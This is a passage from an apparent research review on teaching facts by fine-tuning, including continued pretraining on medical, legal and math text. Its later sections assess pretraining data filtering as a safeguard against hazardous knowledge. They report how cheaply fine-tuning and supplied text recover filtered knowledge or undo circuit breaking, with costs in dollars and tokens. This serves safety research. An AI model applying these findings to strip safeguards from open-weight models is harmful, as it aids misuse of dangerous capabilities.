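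These experiments measured loss on instructions and reasoning, so they don't establish that adapters and full fine-tuning are equally good at teaching facts. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) tested facts taken from map data and got different results. Low-rank adapters learned fewer facts and preserved general abilities, while higher-rank adapters did better on reworded questions but disturbed the model more. Full fine-tuning preserved general abilities well but learned less than medium-rank adapters. Choosing an adapter over full fine-tuning may therefore not reduce forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) likewise found that adapters usually forget less but can forget more when the learning rate is high.

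Raising an adapter's rank does not always help. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), adapters learned to follow multi-step procedures only about half as well as fully fine-tuned models, and raising the rank from 16 to 128 did not improve the results.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) found that errors in Qwen3-8B rose sharply beyond a certain number of facts, and that a higher rank raised that number. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether an adapter is full or suffering from interference. It reports that a full adapter does worse on everything and its lowest achievable loss rises, whereas with interference the lowest loss stays the same and the model increasingly attaches facts to the wrong subjects. That study used only 99 documents and ran each experiment once, so this is at best a promising diagnostic.

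### Adapters written by another network

Instead of training an adapter directly, one can train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate it. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks that read a few sentences, each stating one fact, and produce a rank-4 adapter for a frozen Qwen2.5 model. The training data contained 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata. The hypernetwork usually read four facts at a time, only one of which was relevant to the question.

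Dhankhar and colleagues fitted the final loss with power laws of the form

loss = a × xᵇ

where x is, for example, the size of the frozen model. A more negative b means that loss falls faster as x grows. For the hypernetwork, b was −0.226, so doubling the size of the frozen model cut the loss by about 14%. Doubling the width of the hypernetwork cut it by only about 6%.

| Exponent b for the size of the main model | Same subjects as in training | New subjects, reworded questions |
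|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.107 |
| LoRA | −0.250 | −0.083 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.069 |

Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks generalize better as models grow. Their comparison with fine-tuning is less informative about storing facts, because none of the facts behind the test questions appeared in the training data, so the fine-tuned models could answer correctly only from earlier knowledge or by guessing. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork could read the relevant fact during the test. If it could, it had an advantage much like that of a model that retrieves facts over one that must recall them.

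A large hypernetwork generates these small adapters. In one experiment, it had about 2.5 billion parameters, while the model it generated adapters for had 1.5 billion.

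## What does continued pretraining on a large domain corpus add?

A hospital that wants a model to know medicine has less need to generate varied text about each fact than a gallery that wants a model to know about Odile Marrack. Thousands of medical articles already describe the same diseases and drugs in different words. But a general model has probably already trained on many of those articles, so it is hard to tell how much further training on them adds.

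Three well-documented projects from 2023 and 2024 continued pretraining an existing model on text from a whole field. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) adapted Llama 2 to medicine. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) adapted Mixtral to law. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) adapted Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, to mathematics. The models are no longer current as products, but they show how the method works and what it requires.

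### Four choices

A large domain corpus mentions rare facts more often than a small one and reduces the need to repeat documents. Even so, the smaller Llemma model was trained on its 55-billion-token corpus about three and a half times over. Training on domain text also uses computation that could have gone into general pretraining, and *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of training.

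The learning rate must be high enough for the model to store the new material but low enough to avoid overwriting too much of the old. Azerbayev and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first 500 steps, which avoids large, poorly directed updates at the start, then lowered it toward a thirtieth of its peak to let the model settle. There is no standard value. For example, SaulLM's rate was less than a seventh of the peak rate for the larger Meditron model.

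Developers also mix in some general text, a practice called replay, to keep the model from forgetting its earlier training. This text made up 1% of Meditron's corpus, 2% of SaulLM's and 5% of Llemma's. Colombo and colleagues also made mathematics 5% of SaulLM's corpus because an earlier legal model of theirs had become worse at reasoning.

Continued pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, so it can weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. An SFT stage usually follows to restore this ability or teach it for the first time. SaulLM's SFT stage used about a million general instructions along with machine-written conversations about legal documents. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used a method that requires less compute for their German medical models. They started from models that could already follow instructions,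 trained them on medical web pages, and then blended the new weights with the original ones.

### Medicine, law and mathematics

| Model | Base model | Tokens | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 48 billion | Average of five medical tests | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| SaulLM 54B | Mixtral | Corpus of about 520 billion | Legal reasoning | – | about 7% better |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200 billion | Competition mathematics | 4.5% | 18.0% |
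| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50 billion | Competition mathematics | 12.2% | 25.0% |

These runs were larger than most fine-tuning runs but much smaller than pretraining. Hernández Cano and colleagues describe RedPajama, a trillion-token collection, as an open equivalent of Llama 2's pretraining text. By that measure, training Meditron took less than 5% of the computation used to pretrain Llama 2. At the speed they report, the training lasted about two weeks on 128 processors. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma trained on 10% as many tokens as Code Llama's code stage alone, and the smaller Llemma trained on 40% as many. Mixtral's developer hasn't published its token count, but SaulLM's corpus was about 9% as large as Olmo 3's pretraining text.

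Meditron's recall improved little, despite the rise in its average score. More than half of that rise came from PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about the abstract of a medical paper. The model is given the abstract, so a higher score mostly reflects better reading of abstracts. The new training text included about 16 million abstracts, or about 12% of its tokens. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 57.8% to 59.2%. That average was below Llama 2's after 10, 21 and 31 billion tokens, and passed it only at the end of training. The learning rate was also lowest by then, so the extra text may not be the only reason for the late gain. The 7-billion-parameter Meditron gained 20 points on PubMedQA, though with very noisy scores, and almost nothing on average on the other tests.

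Colombo and colleagues isolated the effect of continued pretraining more carefully by giving the original Mixtral the same instruction and preference training as SaulLM. The only remaining difference was SaulLM's training on the legal corpus. SaulLM did about 7% better overall and improved in every category of the test. Most of those categories involve applying or interpreting rules, and only one involves recalling them.

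Llemma's gains were much larger, but they were in the skill of solving math problems. The larger model's score on school word problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. A model can learn how to set out and solve such problems from mathematical text without memorizing many new facts, so Llemma is weak evidence about how well continued pretraining teaches facts.

### The same models under equal prompting

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) were more skeptical in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They used 13 sets of medical exam and research questions to compare seven medical language models, including both Meditrons, with the exact models these were made from.

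Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score a lot, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried 110 combinations of format and worked examples for each model and kept the best. One model might do best with "### Question:" before each question and another with "**Question**=". To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two models' scores each time. They counted a win or a loss only when the middle 95% of these differences excluded zero.

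Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the study to ten models and to questions about real clinical notes. They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, using LoRA adapters.

| Medical model against its own base | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
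| The same, choosing only among answer letters | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after SFT | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after SFT | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The results depended heavily on the method of comparison. With no examples in the prompt, medical models won 9.0% of the comparisons on medical knowledge. The figure rose to 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues chose prompts to suit only the medical model and did not account for chance. Many published claims of improvement rested on comparisons with one or both of these flaws.

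However, many of the losses were probably failures to answer in the right format, so the results don't show that medical training usually does harm. In the main test, models had to write out an answer in a recognizable form, and an ambiguous answer counted as wrong. When the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, losses fell from 34 of the 89 comparisons to 13, while wins hardly changed.

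A tie also doesn't prove that two models have the same amount of knowledge. Nine of the 13 tests had between 100 and 310 questions. On a test of 150 questions, a gain of three percentage points means four or five more right answers, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

After SFT, the medical models never lost a comparison on medical knowledge and gained an average of 1.6 points. Hernández Cano and colleagues similarly found Meditron-70B 1.8 points ahead of Llama 2 after fine-tuning both. The evidence suggests that continued pretraining has a small but real benefit, which nearly disappears on questions about a patient's notes.

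### Newer medical models

More recent test results are more favorable to medical training. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and summarized each model's results as a weighted win rate against the others. The table gives results on questions with checkable answers. MedGemma is a medical version of Google's open-weight Gemma, and the Baichuan models come from a Chinese company.

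| Medical model | Base model | Base's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

*Medmarks* reports in its text that another model, AntAngelMed, gained 0.035 over its base, but one of the paper's tables implies a gain of only 0.002. The comparison between Baichuan-M2 and its base is also uneven, because only Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering. More importantly, these developers combined several kinds of medical training, so the results can't show what continued pretraining contributed.

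Warner and colleagues used the same prompt for every model on a given benchmark, a practice that Jeong and colleagues had shown can distort comparisons. But Warner's team found that medical models were especially likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a grading program that accepted answers in several forms. Their results are therefore less vulnerable to the formatting failures that probably inflated the losses in the earlier study.

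The gains aren't universal. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) found that a general Llama 3.1 model understood medical jargon better than a medically fine-tuned version on both of their tests.

Doll and colleagues provide better evidence about continued pretraining itself. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. At 18 points during training, they tested each model on multiple-choice questions and had another model compare the trained model's longer answers with those of the original model. The longer answers reached 90% of their eventual improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. Ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement leveled off early, while ratings for factuality kept rising until the end.

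The models evidently learned the style of medical experts before they learned the medical facts, so a developer who judges progress by how answers read might stop training too early. However, only six models had curves clear enough to compare directly, and the difference in timing was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### Why the cases differ

The benefit probably depends on how much of the field's text the base model has already seen. Most of the medical models in the 2024 comparison were trained on PubMed, a public database of medical papers that open pretraining collections often include. After SFT, medical models made from Llama 3 also won less often than those made from the older Llama 2. Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because Colombo and colleagues say Mixtral had probably seen most of their legal text too, yet SaulLM still improved. Mixtral might have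 seen those documents too rarely to learn everything in them.

It is difficult to test what continued pretraining adds because, as *MeditronFO* (2026) points out, the developers of the most popular open-weight base models don't disclose their pretraining data. That project's successors to Meditron include versions of Apertus, OLMo 2 and EuroLLM, whose training data is public, so researchers could check what these base models had already been trained on.

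The measured benefit also depends on the kind of test. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical reviews that pool results from several studies. When the models relied on their own knowledge, the judge models rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's. When retrieval supplied relevant material, neither human experts nor the judge models found a significant difference. This suggests that medical training mainly helped MedGemma recall and organize facts, which matters less when the input contains them. It also fits the near-total ties on clinical notes after SFT, because those questions come with the patient's record.

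A weak base model also has more to gain. BioMistral was the only medical model that beat its base model more often than it lost to it on the 2024 knowledge tests, both with and without worked examples, and the two models scored fairly low. Llemma likewise doubled Code Llama's score from only 12.2%.

### Specialists against current general models

The strongest general models beat the medical ones in *Medmarks*. Gemini 3 Pro led on questions with checkable answers, with a win rate of 0.663, and Baichuan-M3, the best medical model, came eighth. Baichuan-M3 did better on open-ended tasks, coming third behind two versions of GPT-5. It scored 0.568 there, compared with 0.516 for its base model. Google and OpenAI have released stronger general models since then.

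Among small models, a newer general one can also outperform an older specialized one. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved MedGemma 4B by about 17% and another model by 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B had the highest average of all with no medical tuning. Baichuan-M2 similarly scored very slightly below a newer general Qwen model on questions with checkable answers, but stayed ahead on open-ended ones.

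Specialization still makes sense for an organization that must run a small model on its own machines, particularly in a language other than English. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on German medical text. This raised the model's win rate in comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold.

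Some developers now skip this stage. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) adapts base models to medicine with reinforcement learning alone. This may work for skills, but it is unlikely to teach facts the base model lacks, as Tan and colleagues' experiment with hidden codes showed.

### Losses outside the field

Continued pretraining can damage a model's other abilities, although the losses are often modest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared Qwen's specialized coding and mathematics models with their general counterparts and found little to moderate forgetting across many kinds of knowledge. The mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding models, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones. The specialized models rarely improved outside their specialty.

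Training on financial text did even less harm to general performance. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of American company filings. Their loss on such filings fell, while their loss on general text barely changed. But this corpus was less than a hundredth the size of Meditron's, and average loss can stay almost the same even when a model forgets individual facts.

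Mixing in general text can also improve performance within the field. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Hernández Cano and colleagues added 400 million tokens of general text, about 1% of the total, to a corpus of medical papers. After SFT, the average medical score was 56.2%, compared with 54.6% without the general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports the same pattern in code and mathematics. After fine-tuning, models that had kept some general text in the mix did better, both in the specialty and on general web text, than models that had switched entirely to specialized text. These models had only 70 and 160 million parameters, but the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that general text helped a much larger model learn facts from Wikipedia.

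Adding unsuitable text can lower a model's scores in the domain. When Hernández Cano and colleagues mixed 10 billion tokens of code into the medical papers and general text, the average medical score fell from 56.2% to 49.0%. With 2 billion tokens of code, it was 55.5%.

Mixing general text into the training data also doesn't guarantee that a specialized model will remain as useful for other tasks. Colombo and colleagues found that SaulLM, which was trained on such a mix, was slightly worse at following ordinary instructions than the official instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral and Llama 3. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of matching Mistral's and Meta's instruction training, so forgetting may not be the cause.

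A developer can avoid some of these losses by including the specialized text from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested this by giving a small share of pretraining to text from the target field and repeating it as often as necessary:

number of repetitions = total pretraining tokens × share from the field ÷ tokens available in the field

If 2% of a 100-billion-token pretraining run comes from a billion tokens of specialized text, the model sees each document twice. After the same fine-tuning on that text, models that had already seen it in pretraining had lower loss on text from the field than models that had not, and they forgot less of their general training. Anyone who starts from an already pretrained model cannot use this approach and has to add the specialized text afterward.

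## How hard is it to restore knowledge that was filtered out of training?

Developers can leave text about a subject out of pretraining to keep a model from learning it, a practice called data filtering. Teaching the model that subject later requires further training, so filtered models are the cleanest test of how well fine-tuning teaches facts.

Developers often use other safeguards, such as training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or applying "unlearning" methods that try to suppress a subject. These usually leave the knowledge in the weights, so a little fine-tuning can bring it out again. A well-filtered model lacks the knowledge, so fine-tuning has to supply the facts, as it would for Odile Marrack.

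If a filter leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the model, it is harder to tell how much fine-tuning later restores. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by only a third. The filter may have missed some text, or general science knowledge may have been enough to answer many of the questions.

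### Two models that differ only in their reading

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed text related to biological threats. The models were otherwise built and trained alike, so any difference in what they knew came from the filter.

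The filter searched every document for a list of specialist terms and flagged those with two or more. A small classifier was then used to determine whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

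To avoid handling dangerous material, O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, WMDP-Bio. This public multiple-choice test covers background knowledge that someone working on a biological threat would be likely to have. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On another version, in which the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

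The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that the strictest filter slightly lowered scores on the MMLU exam.

### Where the experiment stopped

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the tested subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

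After a small amount of fine-tuning, the model protected by circuit breaking scored as well as the unprotected one. Even training on unrelated text undid the safeguard. Such text could hardly have taught the model the missing knowledge, so this is good evidence that the knowledge had been in the weights all along. The filtered models gained nothing from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards they compared it with.

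The filtered models in this experiment had not fully recovered the lost performance when the researchers stopped fine-tuning at 305 million tokens. According to EleutherAI, every model's score rose during the attack, but the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end. O'Brien, the lead author, gave the same account in an online post, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resist up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites the experiment as showing that this much fine-tuning recovers the lost performance. Full recovery would have taken more, but nobody knows how much more.

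EleutherAI's claim of tamper resistance is also weaker than it may sound, because it counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score stays below the unfiltered model's. A model that closed nine tenths of the gap would still pass. In the post, EleutherAI distinguishes tamper resistance from robustness and says that filtering would not withstand unlimited training on good data.

Part of the resistance would be expected on any subject, since in earlier experiments small amounts of training on plain documents taught models little about current events, even with no safeguard in place. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might have done better, because a failed attempt sets only a lower limit on what attacks can achieve. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that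 missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Its short tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models narrowed the gap on held-out questions but did not close it.

### Text in the input and false text in training

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers on the same harmless stand-in subject. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the input, they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model, because they had learned to read scientific text from the data that the filter let through.

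Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection against most attacks. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model's ability to use text it is given can also be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer the same filtered model to everybody and connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

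O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods about the filtered topics. They had a language model rewrite the kind of text that had been removed, adding errors that were too subtle for a non-expert to notice in one version and drastic in the other. They mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining. The models then seemed to learn the true material slightly more slowly, but the method did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

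O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to guess better on a multiple-choice test. They also think that rewriting documents one at a time produced no consistent set of false beliefs. This second explanation fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false beliefs by writing 40,000 documents around each false claim, all set in the same imaginary world. Doing that for a whole scientific field would take far more work.

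Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behavior. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn toxic behavior from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge, whereas a specialized fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

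### Filtering single words

If a history of the Crimean War contains two paragraphs on treating cholera, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole book or keep those paragraphs. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve related subjects, especially biology.

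The experiments tested two forms of token filtering, loss masking and token removal. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but the loss skips them, just as conventional SFT skips the user's prompt. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. When token filtering and document filtering did equal damage to the model's grasp of medical text, token filtering did less harm to its grasp of biology.

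Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size. The 7,000 figure should be treated with some caution, because the training runs covered only about a hundredfold range of computation and the figure probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest of them.

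The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they wrote their own answers, they could produce fluent nonsense, such as describing bone cysts as a kind of bacteria.

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped even a small share of the labels that marked tokens as medical. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it also removed more useful text.

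The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it was to teach afterward. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical text until its loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's. They did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the unlearned one. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and the one trained with document filtering needed only one and a half times as much.

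The last ratio is surprisingly low, given that O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over post-training methods. The two studies used different models and post-training safeguards. They also measured recovery differently, one by answers to questions and the other by loss on running text, and this difference affects the comparison.

### Protein models and the 80-dollar bill

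Filtering is also a common safeguard for biological models. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. Developers often release the weights, and some have excluded the sequences of certain viruses from training as a precaution.

Earlier tests on genome models, which learn from DNA, had already raised doubts about data filtering. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a joint evaluation by several universities and companies. Scale AI, one of the partners, summarizes the result as evidence that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. In another earlier experiment, researchers improved a filtered genome model by fine-tuning it on excluded data. Maiwald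 and colleagues point out that nobody had trained an unfiltered version of the same model, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored.

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each size, one with viral proteins in its data and one without, on about 315 billion tokens each.

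The filter mainly affected what the models learned about viral proteins. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered models improved considerably from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Filtering therefore hurt large models more than small ones, as Rathi and Radford also found. However, most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the filter worked for any other family.

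Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance almost completely. The table gives the cost of this recovery for the strictest filter, with performance measured by how well the models predicted viral sequences they had not trained on. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The published price for the largest model assumes that a suitable processor rents for $4 an hour. The other two prices and the last column are estimates calculated from the published figures.

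| Size of protein model | Computation for full recovery | Cost | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | about $1 | 0.3–0.5 billion |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $13–15 | 1.0–1.2 billion |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.8–1.4 billion |

At the same price, the original training of the largest model would have cost roughly $19,000, so recovery cost less than half a percent of that. The recovery cost excludes finding and preparing the data, which adds little for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

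As the 650-million-parameter model regained its ability with viral proteins, it became slightly worse at other proteins, a side effect also seen in the experiments on forgetting. The loss was about a twentieth of the gain, far too small to deter anyone from restoring the filtered knowledge.

### Does a larger model resist for longer?

The two studies of scale contradict each other on how the share of original training needed for recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that it shrank as models got larger, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew.

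Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set the length of the original training. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, as is usual, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. The share can therefore fall with model size in Rathi and Radford's study simply because larger models had longer original training.

A third study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), shows how strong this effect can be. It largely copied Rathi and Radford's design and published the number of tokens each model needed to recover the filtered knowledge. With document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text, and one with just over a billion needed about 100,000. That number fell by less than a quarter, but because the larger model had nine times as much pretraining, it fell almost twelvefold as a share of pretraining.

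That doesn't explain everything. For medicine the number of tokens hardly changed with size, while for proteins it at least doubled between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues say that a larger model learns more from each token, but that filtering has also deprived it of more, and in their experiments the second effect was stronger. It is unclear whether it stays stronger as models grow, because the ranges for their two largest models overlap when converted into tokens. They also trained each model only once, and all the models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading open-weight ones.

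DETER is an attempt to strengthen filtering. While the model trains on the filtered text, it periodically takes a step that makes some of the removed documents less probable. In results Glarou and Jaggi posted in November 2026, a model with just over a billion parameters needed 2.1 million tokens to recover the filtered knowledge, more than 20 times as many as after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, and general abilities declined only slightly. Still, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

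These numbers are too small for "recovery" to mean that the model has relearned medicine. By the ratio that Yang and colleagues used for synthetic continued pretraining, 100,000 tokens is about enough to teach a model one short biography. The loss on medical papers is an average over all their tokens, most of which don't state a fact, so a model can lower it considerably by learning how such papers are written. Doll and colleagues' German medical models likewise learned to sound like experts before they became more accurate.

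Loss on running text is a lenient measure of recovery, so it makes every safeguard seem easier to undo than a test of facts would. Glarou and Jaggi's own results also support this. They continued fine-tuning well past the point where the loss on medical papers had recovered, and at the end the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered. The lenient measure probably also explains why document filtering looked so much weaker in Rathi and Radford's retraining test than in *Deep Ignorance*.

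### Ten times a small number

The next table puts the main results side by side. Only the first experiment tested recovery by asking questions.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning, in tokens | Share of original training | Full recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | 0.06% | No, on questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 0.8–1.4 billion | 0.3–0.4% | Yes, on viral sequences |
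| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering, 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Yes, on medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, 1 billion parameters | 2.1 million | 0.01% | Yes, on medical text |

Filtering can be highly tamper-resistant compared with other safeguards and still be cheap to undo, given what an attacker can afford. For example, if one safeguard costs 5 dollars to remove and another costs 50, the second is ten times as resistant, but neither will stop an attacker who can rent a processor for a day.

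Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. They infer that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100, but that is an overstatement because the run didn't fully restore the filtered knowledge. Still, O'Brien and colleagues write that their 10,000 steps are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps could almost certainly manage thousands more.

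O'Brien and colleagues consider the data a bigger obstacle than the computation. The WMDP test questions and the accompanying collections of text cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good training text on such a subject could take a lot of experts' time and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computation. Text with genuinely dangerous content may be even harder to assemble, though they concede that nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

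On this view, filtering mainly protects against people who lack the data. EleutherAI also hopes that resistance will be enough against "data-scarce actors". Filtering protects much less where the removed material is easy to download, as it is for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. One of their results gives some support to controlling the data. When they removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families, so the sequences of other viruses were a poor substitute for the missing ones.

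## What do these limits imply for hazardous knowledge in open-weight models?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can turn the model into derivatives that the developer will never see or test. If fine-tuning can't teach a model much, this might not matter, because a safety evaluation of the original would cover its derivatives too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning adds little knowledge to a model.
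2. A model needs knowledge to be dangerous.
3. The developer's safety evaluation has measured the hazardous knowledge the model already has.
4. Therefore, no derivative can be much more dangerous than the evaluation suggests.

The argument holds for some people and some kinds of training, but not in general. Training on enough text can add knowledge, a model can look facts up or get better at using the ones it has, and an evaluation can miss knowledge when the model refuses to answer.

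### Where the argument holds

Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand questions and answers about an unfamiliar subject will probably get a model that can repeat the answers but has little working knowledge of the subject. Models trained this way often failed on reworded questions, nearly always failed to reverse isolated facts, and rarely combined two new facts unless they wrote out the steps.

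The argument is also fairly sound where good text is scarce. A model can restate a fact in many ways, but its restatements can't add facts that the source neither states nor implies. A person with little source material will therefore gain little, however much computation they have. But it is unsettled how scarce such material is. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list whether obtaining training data is a serious obstacle as an open question, although some of them had suggested in *Deep Ignorance* that it was the main obstacle.

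Fine-tuning a model on a small number of unfamiliar facts can make it wrong about familiar ones and stop it from declining to answer. A novice who can't check the model's answers would get fluent errors without any warning, whereas an expert would notice many of them. The errors therefore give the most protection against misuse by people who know least, but that protection will weaken as fine-tuning methods improve.

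### More text, and text in the input

Fine-tuning adds little knowledge only when the fine-tune is small. Synthetic continued pretraining, with hundreds of generated tokens for each source token, teaches a model far more. Training on a whole field's literature often adds less, probably because the base model has already seen much of it, but this is not reassuring when a developer has deliberately left that literature out of the base model's training data.

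A model can also use a fact that isn't in its weights, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when the right scientific abstract was in the input. A company that hosts a model can monitor what people ask the model to look up, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machine.

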